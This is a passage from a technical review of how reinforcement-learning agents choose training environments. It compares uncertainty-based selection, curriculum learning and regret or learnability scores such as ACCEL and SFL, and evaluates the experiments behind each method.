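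In UARL, the developer sets the parameter and the size of each step in advance, so uncertainty is used only to decide when the range is wide enough, not which environments to train in. UARL widens the range because the critics' estimates for the target still differ, whereas automatic domain randomisation widens it because the agent is succeeding.

The main experiments used five simulated robots, three learning algorithms and three parameters (mass, friction and noise in the starting position), for a total of 45 combinations. The baselines trained on the final, widest parameter range from the start. Danesh and colleagues report that UARL needed fewer samples in 84% of the comparisons, and that the difference was statistically significant in 35%. However, their table of results includes at least ten combinations where UARL needed more samples, so the 84% figure should be no higher than 78%.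 The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of uncertainty, because widening the range on a fixed schedule might have saved as many samples.

When friction for a running robot jumped from 0.5 to 0.8 during an episode, the variance of UARL's critics rose clearly above its normal level, but the variance of ordinary critics didn't. Khan and Šiljak's ensemble had failed to detect a slippery floor, but it had trained with constant friction. UARL's outer data had a friction of 0.6, so its critics had already trained to disagree about a smaller change in the same direction, and the result doesn't show that they would detect a kind of change missing from that data.

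Danesh and colleagues also try to prove that any change in the parameters changes the true values by at least a proportional amount. The proof treats an upper bound as a lower bound, and the claim can't hold in general. For example, repainting the floor changes a parameter but doesn't affect the return of a robot that can't see colour.

The hardware test used ten recorded runs of a safe policy on ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. After training with simulated changes in body mass of up to 1 kg either way, the critics' variance on these recordings was above the threshold. It fell below the threshold, which the method recalculates after each widening, once the range had grown to 3 kg and training had continued. The simulator's default range was 5 kg. The robot then carried a 3 kg load over concrete, carpet and coated stone in one-minute trials without failing.

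The trial shows that a narrower range than the default was sufficient, but not that the critics' estimates were necessary, because the study reports no hardware test of the rejected 1 kg policy or of one trained with the 5 kg range.

Training took only about 10% longer, though memory use doubled from 2 to 4 gigabytes. The bigger obstacles are that UARL varies only one parameter at a time and needs recordings that represent the target environment well. If the recordings miss an important condition, a policy may pass the critics' check without being ready for that condition.

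### What robotics projects use now

Plain randomisation is still standard. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) trained a four-legged robot in 4,096 parallel environments on one consumer graphics card, with random friction and body mass and random pushes every 10 to 15 seconds. The policy worked on the physical robot without further training, but transfer was difficult until the project added a network that had learned how the real motors respond. Similarly, a 2018 walking robot described by He and Xu needed better motor modelling before randomisation of the remaining uncertainty.

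Many projects also change the training conditions on a simple schedule. In *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), gravity rises from zero to its normal strength over the first 130,000 steps, and random pushes begin only after that. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to move in a human style, introduces rough ground halfway through the training of its first policy, so that the robot can learn the style on flat ground first.

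Other methods widen the randomisation ranges as performance improves. *ADEPT* (2026), which trains robot hands, draws some parameters uniformly at every reset and widens the ranges of others when the success rate passes a threshold. *Isaac Lab* includes automatic domain randomisation as a built-in option. *HORIZON* (2026) returns to an earlier checkpoint if a wider range damages the policy, then tries a smaller extension. These rules use step counts or measured performance, which a developer can check more easily than an ensemble's disagreement.

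According to He and Xu, the ranges still come mostly from trial and error. Language models can now propose them, and in one system the proposed ranges matched those designed by people. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) warns that narrow ranges may miss the real robot's behaviour, while broad ones may make the policy overcautious or unstable.

The wide use of random sampling does not prove that it is the best choice. He and Xu graded one claim from each of 185 papers on robot transfer and found no independent replication that met their definition. Still, to be worth adopting, an adaptive method has to beat random sampling from a tuned range, which is harder than beating random sampling from an arbitrary one. In JaxNav, a simulated robot-navigation task, leading methods based on estimated regret struggled to improve on random sampling.

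When real conditions lie outside any reasonable randomisation range, some researchers now collect real data instead of widening the range. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) first train a two-legged robot with ordinary randomisation. They then use a batch of recordings from the physical robot to correct a learned model of its movement, and continue training the policy inside that model. They tested the approach with loads of up to 80% of the robot's weight and on an oiled floor. Their model includes an ensemble, but they use its disagreement for the opposite purpose from WAKER, to discourage the policy from exploiting situations that the model predicts poorly.

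## How uncertainty-based selection differs from curriculum learning

The most familiar kind of curriculum orders tasks from easy to hard, as when a robotics project raises gravity in stages or introduces rough ground late. Uncertainty-based selection also changes what the agent trains on over time, so whether it counts as curriculum learning depends on the definition.

### Two definitions of a curriculum

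Under the narrow definition of curriculum learning, the agent builds up knowledge over a sequence of tasks so that it can finally solve a difficult target task (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Curriculum reinforcement learning with measurable task representation learning*). Value disagreement sampling and WAKER don't fit this definition because neither has a target task.

In research on unsupervised environment design, "curriculum" has a broader meaning. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* describes environment design as a game in which a teacher generates a curriculum for a student. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues call the result an *autocurriculum*. In this sense, any rule that selects environments in response to the agent produces a curriculum, including a rule based on uncertainty.

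The broad definition doesn't require the order to run from easy to hard. An uncertainty score is higher where the networks have less experience, so it may favour a simple environment that the agent has rarely visited. The table compares uncertainty with a fixed order and with learning progress, a rule that picks the tasks where the agent's results are changing fastest.

| | Fixed order, easy to hard | Learning progress | Uncertainty |
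|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the difficulty measure | A person's judgement | Changes in the agent's results | Disagreement between predictions |
| Order of environments | Fixed in advance | Adapts to the agent | Adapts to the agent |
| Final target task | Usually | Optional | Usually none |
| When earlier environments return | Only if the designer schedules them | When results there change, even for the worse | When predictions there diverge again |

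The last row matters because agents forget. Suppose the robot spends a long time in spiral mazes and gets worse at short corridors. A fixed order that has moved on to spirals will not return to corridors. A learning-progress rule will select them more often, provided that it still occasionally tests the robot in one. An ensemble may not, because critics trained on the robot's old successes can still agree that it will succeed. Many adaptive methods therefore also draw some environments at random.

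### Curricula set by hand

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *GACL* that robotics still relies mainly on curricula designed by people, which take a lot of engineering effort and depend on subjective choices. The standard terrain curriculum for legged robots is a compromise in which a person supplies the scale of difficulty and the robot's results determine how fast it moves along that scale.

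Gilewicz and colleagues included a version of this curriculum in their benchmark. Each group of 32 simulated robots keeps one random terrain for the whole run. The simulator can render that terrain at eleven strengths, from flat to full difficulty. A group starts at one of the six lowest strengths and moves up when at least half of its robots succeed. It moves down when its robots cover, on average, less than half the commanded distance. After passing the highest strength, the group moves to a random one, so easier versions come back.

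The benchmark tested every method on five robots and four sets of terrain. In 13 of these 20 cases, the terrain curriculum's result was the best or not significantly worse than the best. No other method did this in as many cases, and domain randomisation over the full range never did. Two simpler rules in the benchmark help show why. One trains on random terrain at a tenth of full difficulty, and the other gives each random terrain a random difficulty. The table shows success rates on two of the robots.

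| Training terrain | Go1, random terrain | Go1, new types of terrain | Barkour, random terrain | Barkour, new types of terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy only | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Mixed difficulty, no order | 61.2% | 42.5% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| Terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |

The random terrain was at a quarter of full difficulty, and training on easy terrain matched the curriculum there. No method trained on the new terrain types, such as regular staircases and trenches, and on these the curriculum was ahead by 7 points on Go1 and 14 on Barkour. Mixing difficulties without an order closed about half of that gap. The rest could be due to the order, although the curriculum probably also spent a different share of its time at each difficulty. On two other robots, Spot and W01-TEK, the curriculum and the unordered mixture scored within about two points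 of each other on both kinds of terrain, so an order doesn't always help.

### Learning progress

A learning-progress rule replaces the person's scale with the agent's own results. The best-known version for continuous environment parameters is ALP-GMM, which Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*. It measures absolute learning progress as

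ALP(θ) = |r(θ) − r(θ′)|,

where r(θ) is the total reward from the latest episode and θ′ is the most similar environment the agent has tried before. Because of the absolute value, a fall in reward counts as much as a rise. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the agent in N random environments and calculate ALP for each.
2. Fit several Gaussian mixture models to the last N pairs of θ and ALP. Each model describes the pairs as a number of overlapping clusters. Keep the model with the best balance between fit and simplicity.
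3. For each of the next N episodes, draw θ at random from the full range with a small fixed probability. Otherwise, choose a cluster with probability proportional to its average ALP, and draw θ from that cluster.
4. Calculate ALP for the new episodes and return to step 2.

A later variant, *Self-Paced Absolute Learning Progress as a Regularized Approach to Curriculum Learning* (2023), uses the same comparison with the nearest earlier environment.

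ALP-GMM favours environments where the robot's performance is changing, rather than those where an ensemble disagrees because data is missing. Like TEACH, it would therefore pick the half-learned corridor that an ensemble passes over, but it can't calculate absolute learning progress (ALP) for a maze until the robot has run there.

Chance can also easily distort measured learning progress. Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise, and the robot's success rate p is constant. Two episodes then have different outcomes with probability 2p(1−p), so this is the average ALP even though the robot is learning nothing. For the door that opens in half of all episodes, the average is 0.50. For a corridor where the robot's success rate has risen from 0.4 to 0.6 since the last visit, it is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. The two would be very hard to tell apart by ALP, while an ensemble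 with enough data would at least give the door a low score.

Averaging several episodes before taking the difference reduces this problem. With 32 episodes per visit, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.125 from chance alone, so a rise of 0.2 would often be distinguishable from noise. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and Clune, 2021) defined progress as the change in a task's probability of success and found that it reliably identified which Minecraft tasks an agent could learn next.

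The robot benchmark tested learning progress as a score for ACCEL, a replay method that also makes small edits to its stored levels. The score was the average return over 32 episodes minus the average from the previous visit. On Go1's random terrain, it raised success from 53.7% with ACCEL's usual score, which is based on the critic's errors, to 64.0%, the best result there. But success fell from 45.1% to 40.4% on new types of terrain, and from 38.3% to 30.1% on Barkour. This may be because progress is fastest on easy terrain, so the agent practised too little on harder terrain.

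### A curriculum based on the policy's uncertainty

*Autonomous Curriculum Design via Relative Entropy Based Task Modifications* (Satici, Wang and Roberts, 2025) uses uncertainty to build a curriculum in the narrow sense, one that ends with a target task. Its method, READ-C, changes only the state in which an episode starts. The agent first trains on the target task. READ-C then moves the starting point to the visited state where the agent's policy is most uncertain. Training continues from there until the uncertainty has gone ten episodes without falling. After four such steps, the agent returns to the original starting point.

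READ-C measures uncertainty in state s as the relative entropy between a reference policy P\* and the agent's policy P:

D(s) = Σ_a P\*(a|s) · log[P\*(a|s) / P(a|s)],

where the sum runs over the possible actions a. In the first version of the method, P\* comes from a teacher that has already learned the target task.

Satici and colleagues describe this score as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but it is closer to a measure of error. Suppose that at a junction the teacher goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. An undecided agent, at 0.5 for each, scores 0.08. An agent that prefers the wrong way, at 0.3 for left and 0.7 for right, scores 0.34, about four times as much. Several networks that all gave these same wrong probabilities would show no disagreement. *Improving RL Efficiency via Online Autonomous Curricula based on Agent Uncertainty* (Satici, 2025) describes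 READ-C as the first curriculum algorithm, as far as the author knows, to quantify an agent's uncertainty relative to the optimal policy, which lets it detect confident mistakes.

A teacher that can already do the target task is rarely available, so the second version estimates D(s) with a regression model. The model is trained on a smaller version of the task, where training a teacher takes much less time. It uses several inputs, including how evenly the agent's policy spreads its choices and how much the policy has changed since an earlier checkpoint. The change in policy is a form of learning progress, so the second version also draws on that.

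Satici and colleagues ran each method 25 times on a task where the agent had to collect a key and open a lock in a 20 by 20 grid with pits and obstacles. The self-assessed version of READ-C learned faster on average than direct training, but its confidence interval overlapped with that of an older method, which selects whichever task changes the policy most. The gap between READ-C and the older method widened when they counted the 245,000 training steps the older method uses to choose tasks. They did not count the steps READ-C uses for its teacher and regression model in the small grid, so the true saving is smaller.

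The most informative baseline started episodes at random points near the goals. It performed about as well as READ-C, though its curriculum phase took longer. The teacher version also improved when Satici and colleagues restricted it to the 20% of regions closest to a reward. In this task, knowing where the goal was seems to have helped about as much as measuring the policy's uncertainty.

### Following known prerequisites

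A developer may know more about a set of environments than their order on a single scale of difficulty. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, represent this knowledge as a graph in which a link from one environment to another means that training in the first should help with the second. Their maze graph starts from an empty room, and each link adds one to five blocks. In their graph of terrains for a two-legged walker, each link makes one or more features harder, for example by widening a gap.

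Their method, PATH, has two stages. In the first, it follows many random paths through the graph at once. When the agent's average return in an environment reaches a threshold, PATH moves to a random successor. If the agent has not reached the threshold after a set number of tries, PATH abandons the path and starts a new one. This limit is necessary because a successor isn't always an easy next step, since one extra block can close the only route to the exit.

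In the second stage, PATH trains the agent more in regions it has not mastered. PATH scores each environment by how far the agent's results exceeded the critic's forecasts, and favours high scores. When the agent masters one of these environments, PATH adds several of its successors and drops the environments with the lowest scores. It also regularly returns to the start of the graph so the agent can relearn anything it has forgotten. A person supplies the links between environments, but PATH adapts the route through them to the agent, and there is no final target task.

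Liu and Chen trained PPO agents with five seeds and gave every method 20,000 policy updates. The table shows the share of test environments that the agents solved.

| Method | Ten hand-designed mazes | 1,000 random mazes | 1,000 random terrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 66% | 95.0% | 1% |
| Prioritised level replay | 79% | 97.7% | 2% |
| ACCEL | 84% | 97.6% | 4% |
| PATH | 98% | 99.4% | 11% |

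ACCEL is the most useful comparison because it also starts from easy environments and makes the same kinds of edit. PATH beats ACCEL by about two standard errors on the hand-designed mazes and by more on terrain. Scores on terrain were low partly because most of the random terrains were too hard for any of the trained agents.

PATH was still in its first stage when training ended, so the second stage did not contribute to the maze result. Random paths and a mastery check were enough to beat ACCEL, which edits a level without waiting for the agent to master it. PATH also needed less computation, about 50 hours per run on one graphics processor, compared with 100 for ACCEL and prioritised replay.

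On terrain, PATH switched to the second stage after 8,000 updates. The first stage alone improved quickly and then plateaued, the second alone improved more slowly but for longer, and the combination did best. PATH took about 100 hours per run, compared with 160 for ACCEL. Liu and Chen did not compare it with random sampling from easy environments, which was a very strong baseline on the four-legged robots, or with any method that uses uncertainty or learning progress.

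CURATE, by Lee, Ke and colleagues (2026), keeps a final target, a set of hard tasks with sparse rewards, and moves from the easiest tasks towards the hardest as the agent improves. *Exploration by Exploitation*, an earlier version of the paper, explains that an agent that exploits what it learned in easier tasks explores harder ones more effectively, because it reaches parts of them that random actions would miss.

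### Whether the order itself explains the gain

A curriculum could work because of the order of its environments or because of the environments themselves. Liu and David (2026) provide a test that separates these explanations in *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments*. Their agent drives a fire engine across an 8 by 8 grid and must reach the far corner without entering a burning tile. They measure a map's complexity as the share of routes that fire blocks, counting only routes that go right and down. Starting from a hard target map, a genetic algorithm makes small random changes and keeps a set of maps with varied complexity. The agent then trains on six maps in order of complexity, ending with the target.

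They compared this curriculum with 30 random sequences of six maps and with the same sequences sorted by complexity. The table shows success rates on the target map.

| Training steps per map | Generated curriculum | Random sequences | Random sequences, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 10% | 13% |
| 50,000 | 100% | 47% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 63% | 63% |

Sorting the random sequences made almost no difference, so order alone can't explain why the generated curriculum succeeded. The choice of maps apparently mattered more, and the gaps between them may have been critical. An agent that began with the fourth map and continued through the last two reached 100% after 150,000 steps in total. One that began with the fifth failed completely, as did one that trained on the target alone for 300,000 steps.

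The comparison is less conclusive than it looks in the table. The 100% comes from a single generated curriculum, while the 63% means that 19 of 30 agents succeeded. Liu and David also don't state whether the random sequences ended with the target map, as the generated one did. If they didn't, that could account for much of the difference. Direct training may also have failed for another reason. Agents returned to fully random exploration on each new map, so an agent trained on only one map never returned to it.

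The study also shows that a sensible difficulty scale can mislead. The third map had only three burning tiles and a complexity of 0.48, near the middle of the scale. An agent trained directly on it failed to collect positive reward, although agents did so on the fourth and fifth maps, which rank as harder on the scale.

### When a known order should do better

When rewards are sparse and an agent has never succeeded, an adaptive rule has very little information for choosing environments. The agent's success rate is zero everywhere, so its learning progress is zero too, and the members of an ensemble trained only on failures may all predict failure. If the robot needs 20 correct moves in a row and chooses among four directions at random, it will succeed about once in 10¹² attempts. If every maze is this hard, choosing the uncertain ones would not help.

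Starting training close to the goal solves this problem. From three moves away, the same robot succeeds about once in 64 attempts, which is enough for learning to begin. Robohub's *reverse curriculum generation for reinforcement learning agents* describes such a method for a robot arm that has to place a ring on a peg. From most starting positions, random exploration never gets the ring onto the peg, so training starts near the finished position and then moves to positions farther away. The developer chooses this direction, and the agent's performance determines when to move on.

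A known order is also better when one parameter, such as the width of a gap, clearly controls difficulty. The designer can then set the pace by counting the agent's successes, without training an ensemble or checking its variance. Uncertainty is more useful when many parameters interact and nobody can rank the environments reliably, or when the difficulty scale is misleading, as it was for the third fire map.

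The two approaches could also work together. PATH uses a known order to decide which environments are within reach and a score to choose among them. Ensemble disagreement could replace that score, and by then the agent would have had enough successes for the critics to learn from. Liu and Chen didn't test this. The closest available comparison between a known order and an uncertainty score is READ-C's key-and-lock task, where starting near the goal did about as well as seeking uncertain states.

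## Regret estimates and measured success rates as alternative signals

Prioritised level replay and ACCEL, the strongest baselines in PATH's experiments, favour environments where they estimate the agent has high *regret*, meaning it could have done much better. Some newer methods use the agent's measured success rate instead. Both signals are meant to show directly whether the agent can still improve, whereas disagreement between critics shows this only indirectly.

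### What regret measures

The regret of policy π in environment θ is

Regret_θ(π) = J_θ(π\*_θ) − J_θ(π),

where π\*_θ is the best possible policy for that environment. In the walled-off maze from earlier, even the best policy has a return of 0, so regret is 0 and a selector that looks for high regret has no reason to choose it. The door that opens in half of all episodes also has zero regret once the robot goes straight to it, because no policy can succeed more than half the time. The half-learned corridor has a regret of 0.5, since a better policy would always get through.

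Calculating regret requires knowing the best return in every candidate environment. In a small maze, a program can work this out by finding the shortest path. For most simulated robots, the developer would have to train a separate agent in each environment until it stopped improving, which would take far more computation than the training that regret is supposed to guide. Practical methods therefore estimate regret.

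Exact regret can also mislead. Suppose two mazes look identical from the start, but the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the robot has time to try only one side. The best policy for each maze always succeeds, but a robot that can't tell them apart succeeds half the time on average. Its average regret stays at 0.5 however long it trains, so a selector keeps choosing these mazes. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) lists this problem, known as regret stagnation, among the reasons to consider other scores.

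### PAIRED's second agent

Dennis and colleagues estimated regret by training a second agent. Their method is called PAIRED, for protagonist antagonist induced regret environment design. The protagonist is the agent the developer wants to train, and the antagonist stands in for the best policy. Each round goes as follows:

1. A third network, the teacher, generates an environment θ.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist both attempt it.
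3. The estimated regret is J_θ(antagonist) − J_θ(protagonist).
4. Reinforcement learning updates the two agents to raise their own returns, and the teacher to raise the estimated regret.

If the antagonist solves a maze in 80% of attempts and the protagonist in 30%, the teacher's reward is 0.5. If the maze is impossible, both fail and the reward is 0. Once the protagonist has mastered simple mazes, the teacher can earn a reward only by building harder ones that the antagonist can still solve.

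The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the antagonist performs. When both agents fail in a maze that a better policy would solve, the estimated regret is 0, but the true regret may be 1. Each agent also needs millions of training samples, as Li, Li and Varakantham (2025) point out in *Marginal Benefit Driven RL Teacher for Unsupervised Environment Design*. In their maze experiments, PAIRED performed poorly and domain randomisation was a strong baseline. They attribute PAIRED's poor performance to the teacher having to place many blocks before it receives any reward.

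### ACCEL's edits and two estimates from a critic

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced ACCEL, which needs only one agent and one desktop graphics processor. ACCEL extends the robust version of prioritised level replay by editing levels. After training the agent in a stored level, it makes a few random changes to that level, such as adding a wall. It then runs the agent in the edited level without training, and stores the level if its estimated regret is high enough.

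A small change to a useful level is more likely to produce another useful level than a random draw is. Over many rounds, the edits can add up to mazes that random sampling would almost never produce.

Without an antagonist, these methods estimate regret from the critic's forecasts. One common estimate is *positive value loss*,

PVL = (1/T) Σ_t max(Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} δ_k, 0),

where δ_k is the temporal-difference error defined earlier. It resembles the original score in prioritised level replay, except that it counts only results that were better than the critic's forecast. The other is *maximum Monte Carlo*,

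MaxMC = (1/T) Σ_t (R_max − V(o_t)),

where R_max is the highest return the agent has ever obtained in that level and V(o_t) is the critic's forecast from the observation at step t.

A simple case shows how much positive value loss (PVL) and maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) depend on the critic. Suppose the only reward in a maze is 1 at the exit, with no discounting and λ = 1. Let p be the agent's success rate and V the critic's value estimate at the start. At the first step, PVL averages p(1 − V), and MaxMC is 1 − V if the agent has ever reached the exit. If the critic is accurate, V = p, so PVL averages p(1 − p), which is learnability, and MaxMC is 1 − p, which is the true regret in any maze that the best policy always solves.

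If the critic cannot distinguish between mazes and predicts the same value c for all of them, PVL becomes p(1 − c), which rises with the success rate p. MaxMC becomes 1 − c for every maze the agent has ever solved and −c for the rest. Both scores are then higher for mazes the agent can already solve.

### The correlation test on 2,500 levels

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in a trained agent. Its simulator, JaxNav, places a wheeled robot in an 11-metre-square map with random walls. The robot controls its forward speed and rate of turning. It senses the distances to nearby obstacles and the direction of its goal but sees little of the map, so its critic has little information about how hard the level is.

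Rutherford and colleagues ran the best agent trained by prioritised level replay with MaxMC on random levels, then selected 2,500 of them spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. They ran the agent again on each level and compared the MaxMC and PVL scores with its success rate. The correlation was 0.61 for MaxMC and 0.51 for PVL, whereas an accurate regret estimate would have fallen as success rose, at least in solvable levels. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability. PVL correlated weakly, but its scores varied so much that solved levels often ranked alongside learnable ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the critic's poor predictions are the cause.

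The test used one agent in one simulator. The records of the levels in each method's store, averaged over training and three seeds, are broader evidence.

| Levels | Average success rate | Median success rate | Average learnability (maximum 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised level replay with PVL | 85% | 96% | 0.01 |
| Prioritised level replay with MaxMC | 84% | 98% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 100% | 0.01 |
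| Random levels | 69% | 99% | 0.01 |
| Chosen by measured learnability | 59% | 61% | 0.22 |

Compared with random sampling, the stores held fewer levels that the agent always failed, but hardly any more that it could learn from. The agent had already mastered most of the replayed levels.

### Sampling for Learnability

Their alternative, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), measures the success rate directly and makes no use of the critic's forecasts. With its default settings, it works as follows:

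1. Draw 5,000 random levels and run the current policy for 2,000 steps in each, restarting after every episode. Don't update the policy.
2. Calculate the success rate p in each level, and store the 1,000 levels with the highest p(1 − p).
3. For the next 50 updates, train on batches of 256 levels, half drawn evenly from the store and half drawn at random.
4. Discard the store and return to step 1.

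Rutherford and colleagues justify the score p(1 − p) as an expected improvement, where p is the chance of a successful episode to learn from and 1 − p is the room left to improve. They also cite a proof that choosing the highest score gives the greatest expected improvement at each step in two simple learning settings.

The default settings were not the best everywhere. In JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues stored only 100 levels and trained on nothing else.

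### Results in four domains

SFL was tested in four domains. Two used JaxNav, one with a single robot and the other with four robots that must avoid one another. The third was Minigrid, a standard set of partly visible mazes, and the fourth was XLand-Minigrid, where each task combines a goal with its own rules for how objects interact.

Many earlier studies tested agents on a few hand-drawn mazes, which reveal little about an agent's worst failures. Rutherford and colleagues instead measured CVaR, as in the WAKER experiments, on 10,000 random levels, keeping only solvable ones. They ran each agent ten times per level, then reran it on the α% of levels where it did worst to calculate its average success there. The new runs are needed because a level can look bad by chance. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on a level has about a 7% chance of succeeding in seven or fewer of ten attempts,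 so reusing the first results would make every agent look less robust than it is.

SFL had the best CVaR of the practical methods in all four domains. The paper's pairwise comparisons can also be used to count how many of the 10,000 levels each method's agents solved at least 90% of the time, averaged over seeds.

| Method | JaxNav, one robot | JaxNav, four robots | Minigrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFL | 9,797 | 8,284 | 9,864 |
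| Domain randomisation | 9,386 | 7,096 | 9,643 |
| Prioritised level replay with MaxMC | 9,625 | 6,843 | 9,820 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 9,459 | 4,943 | 9,836 |

With four robots, both regret-based methods did worse than random sampling, and ACCEL did much worse. Both methods beat random sampling in the other two domains, though ACCEL's lead was small with one robot. The preprint's conclusion that leading methods either fail to beat domain randomisation or need substantial tuning to do so is therefore fair for JaxNav but too harsh for Minigrid. ACCEL had 270 tuning runs and SFL had 60, so less tuning can't explain the poor results. However, Rutherford and colleagues tuned both ACCEL and SFL with one robot and reused those settings with four.

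SFL's advantage was mostly on difficult levels. With one robot, every method solved at least 96% of attempts on average, so an ordinary average would have hidden most of the difference. In Minigrid, all methods performed similarly on the hand-designed mazes and on random mazes with half as many walls.

True regret also worked well. For JaxNav with one robot, Rutherford and colleagues built a version of SFL that scored levels by 1 − p and drew only from solvable levels, which made its score close to true regret. This version was the only method to match SFL on both the worst levels and the hand-designed ones. When it could draw from all levels, it selected impossible ones and did badly. These results support the theory behind regret, provided that something other than the agent's failures can identify impossible levels.

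Replacing MaxMC with learnability improved both prioritised level replay and ACCEL, which supports the claim that their scores were the main weakness. A version of SFL that gave equal weight to every level with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 did worse than scoring levels by p(1 − p), but still beat the regret-based methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid. Much of the benefit may therefore come from leaving out levels the agent always solves or always fails.

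### The cost of extra rollouts

SFL runs 5,000 levels for 2,000 steps each, or 10 million steps, every time it fills its store. In JaxNav with one robot, the next 50 updates use about 6.6 million steps. Scoring therefore takes up about 60% of the simulation, far more than the fifth to a quarter that Gilewicz and colleagues measured for replay methods.

The scoring runs take little time in a fast simulator. JaxNav runs thousands of copies in parallel on a graphics processor, and scoring needs no gradient calculations. Training with one robot took 46 minutes with SFL, 42 with domain randomisation and 84 with robust prioritised level replay. In Minigrid, scoring added 2.2 seconds to an iteration of 38 seconds.

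The overhead was larger with four robots, where SFL took about 25 hours on one machine and ACCEL about 18. Both ran for the same number of updates, so part of SFL's lead there could reflect its extra computation. In XLand-Minigrid, Rutherford and colleagues matched training times, and SFL still performed better. A slow simulator could make the method impractical. If every reset took three seconds, as in the building simulator that Jang and colleagues used, resetting 5,000 candidates one after another would take more than four hours each time SFL refilled its store.

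SFL also needs tasks that clearly end in success or failure, and Rutherford and colleagues designed it for deterministic environments. It finds learnable levels by random sampling, which may fail when valid levels are very rare.

### Five environments under six rules

An invented example compares these signals with ensemble disagreement. Three critics predict the robot's chance of success in five environments.

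| Environment | Critics' predictions | True success rate | Best possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, impossible | 0.01, 0.02, 0.00 | 0 | 0 |
| B, barely tried | 0.05, 0.40, 0.15 | 0.1 | 1 |
| C, irreducible coin flip | 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D, partly learned | 0.30, 0.60, 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| E, mastered | 0.98, 0.99, 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

The robot can improve only in B and D. The next table shows how often each rule would choose each environment. The disagreement, learnability and true regret rules choose each environment with probability proportional to its score. For disagreement, the score is the standard deviation of the predictions.

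| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Easiest first | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Lowest score | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Disagreement | 2% | 41% | 2% | 52% | 2% |
| Learnability | 0% | 15% | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| True regret | 0% | 64% | 0% | 36% | 0% |

The lowest-score rule always chooses A, which is always a mistake. The robot has already mastered E, so choosing E is now a mistake too, except for an occasional episode to prevent forgetting. A sensible easiest-first curriculum would move on from E. Uniform sampling spends 60% of its episodes in A, C and E.

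Learnability gives the coin flip as much practice as D, which is its one serious error. MaxMC would do the same even with an accurate critic, because one lucky success sets R_max to 1 and leaves an apparent regret of 0.5. Disagreement avoids this because the critics' predictions all converge on one half after enough coin flips.

Learnability also depends on how many attempts the algorithm makes. If it ran the robot five times in B, there would be a 59% chance that every attempt failed, in which case B would score 0. The critics can flag B from its description alone if they receive θ as input.

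The example is unusually favourable to disagreement because the critics happen to disagree about D. If they predicted 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 for D, as they might for the half-learned corridor, selecting by disagreement would yield D in only about 5% of episodes and B in 82%.

### A selector with a convergence guarantee

The proofs for PAIRED, ACCEL and robust prioritised level replay describe what happens if training reaches an equilibrium. Monette and colleagues gave the first proof that a method of this kind converges. Their selector learns a probability yᵢ for each of a fixed set of levels, while the agent learns its weights φ. The two solve

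min_φ max_y [Σᵢ yᵢ sᵢ(φ) + αH(y)],

where sᵢ is the agent's regret in level i, H(y) = −Σᵢ yᵢ log yᵢ is the entropy of the selector's distribution, and α is a positive constant. Without the entropy term, the selector would put all its probability on the level with the highest regret. With it, the best response to any set of scores is yᵢ ∝ exp(sᵢ/α), the Boltzmann distribution that WAKER also uses.

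Monette and colleagues proved that if the selector learns much faster than the agent, the algorithm finds a policy that small changes to its parameters φ can hardly improve against the selector's best response. The required number of updates can grow as 1/ε⁴, so halving the tolerance ε can take 16 times as many. The proof requires the selector's gain to equal the agent's loss, so it covers regret or negative return as the score, but not learnability. It also assumes a fixed set of levels and plain gradient steps, so it doesn't apply to the version they tested, which used PPO and usually replaced low-scoring levels with new ones.

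Neither regret nor learnability was better in every experiment. In Minigrid, where a program could calculate the true regret, the new method performed by far the best on the worst levels when it used regret. In XLand-Minigrid, where it had only estimates of regret, it improved considerably on earlier methods when it used learnability, but not when it used PVL. It also took three and a half hours there, compared with more than nine for SFL.

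The third test was Craftax, a survival and crafting game whose returns are not simply success or failure. For such cases, Monette and colleagues generalised learnability to

σᵢ · N(μᵢ | μ, σ²),

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the agent's returns in level i, and N is a bell curve centred on the average return μ over all levels, with variance σ². The bell curve is there because returns also varied widely in some levels where the agent did very badly. With this score, both SFL and the new method beat prioritised level replay in Craftax. Rutherford and Beukman are also co-authors of this study, so it isn't an independent confirmation of SFL.

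### Improving the regret estimate

The regret estimate in *TRACED* adds a learned model's prediction error to PVL, a critic-based score. The method also uses *co-learnability*, the average fall in estimated regret across the levels replayed in the next round. A high value suggests that training on one level helped with others. However, all levels in the same batch receive the same value, so it is only a rough measure of what any single level contributed. The method otherwise follows ACCEL.

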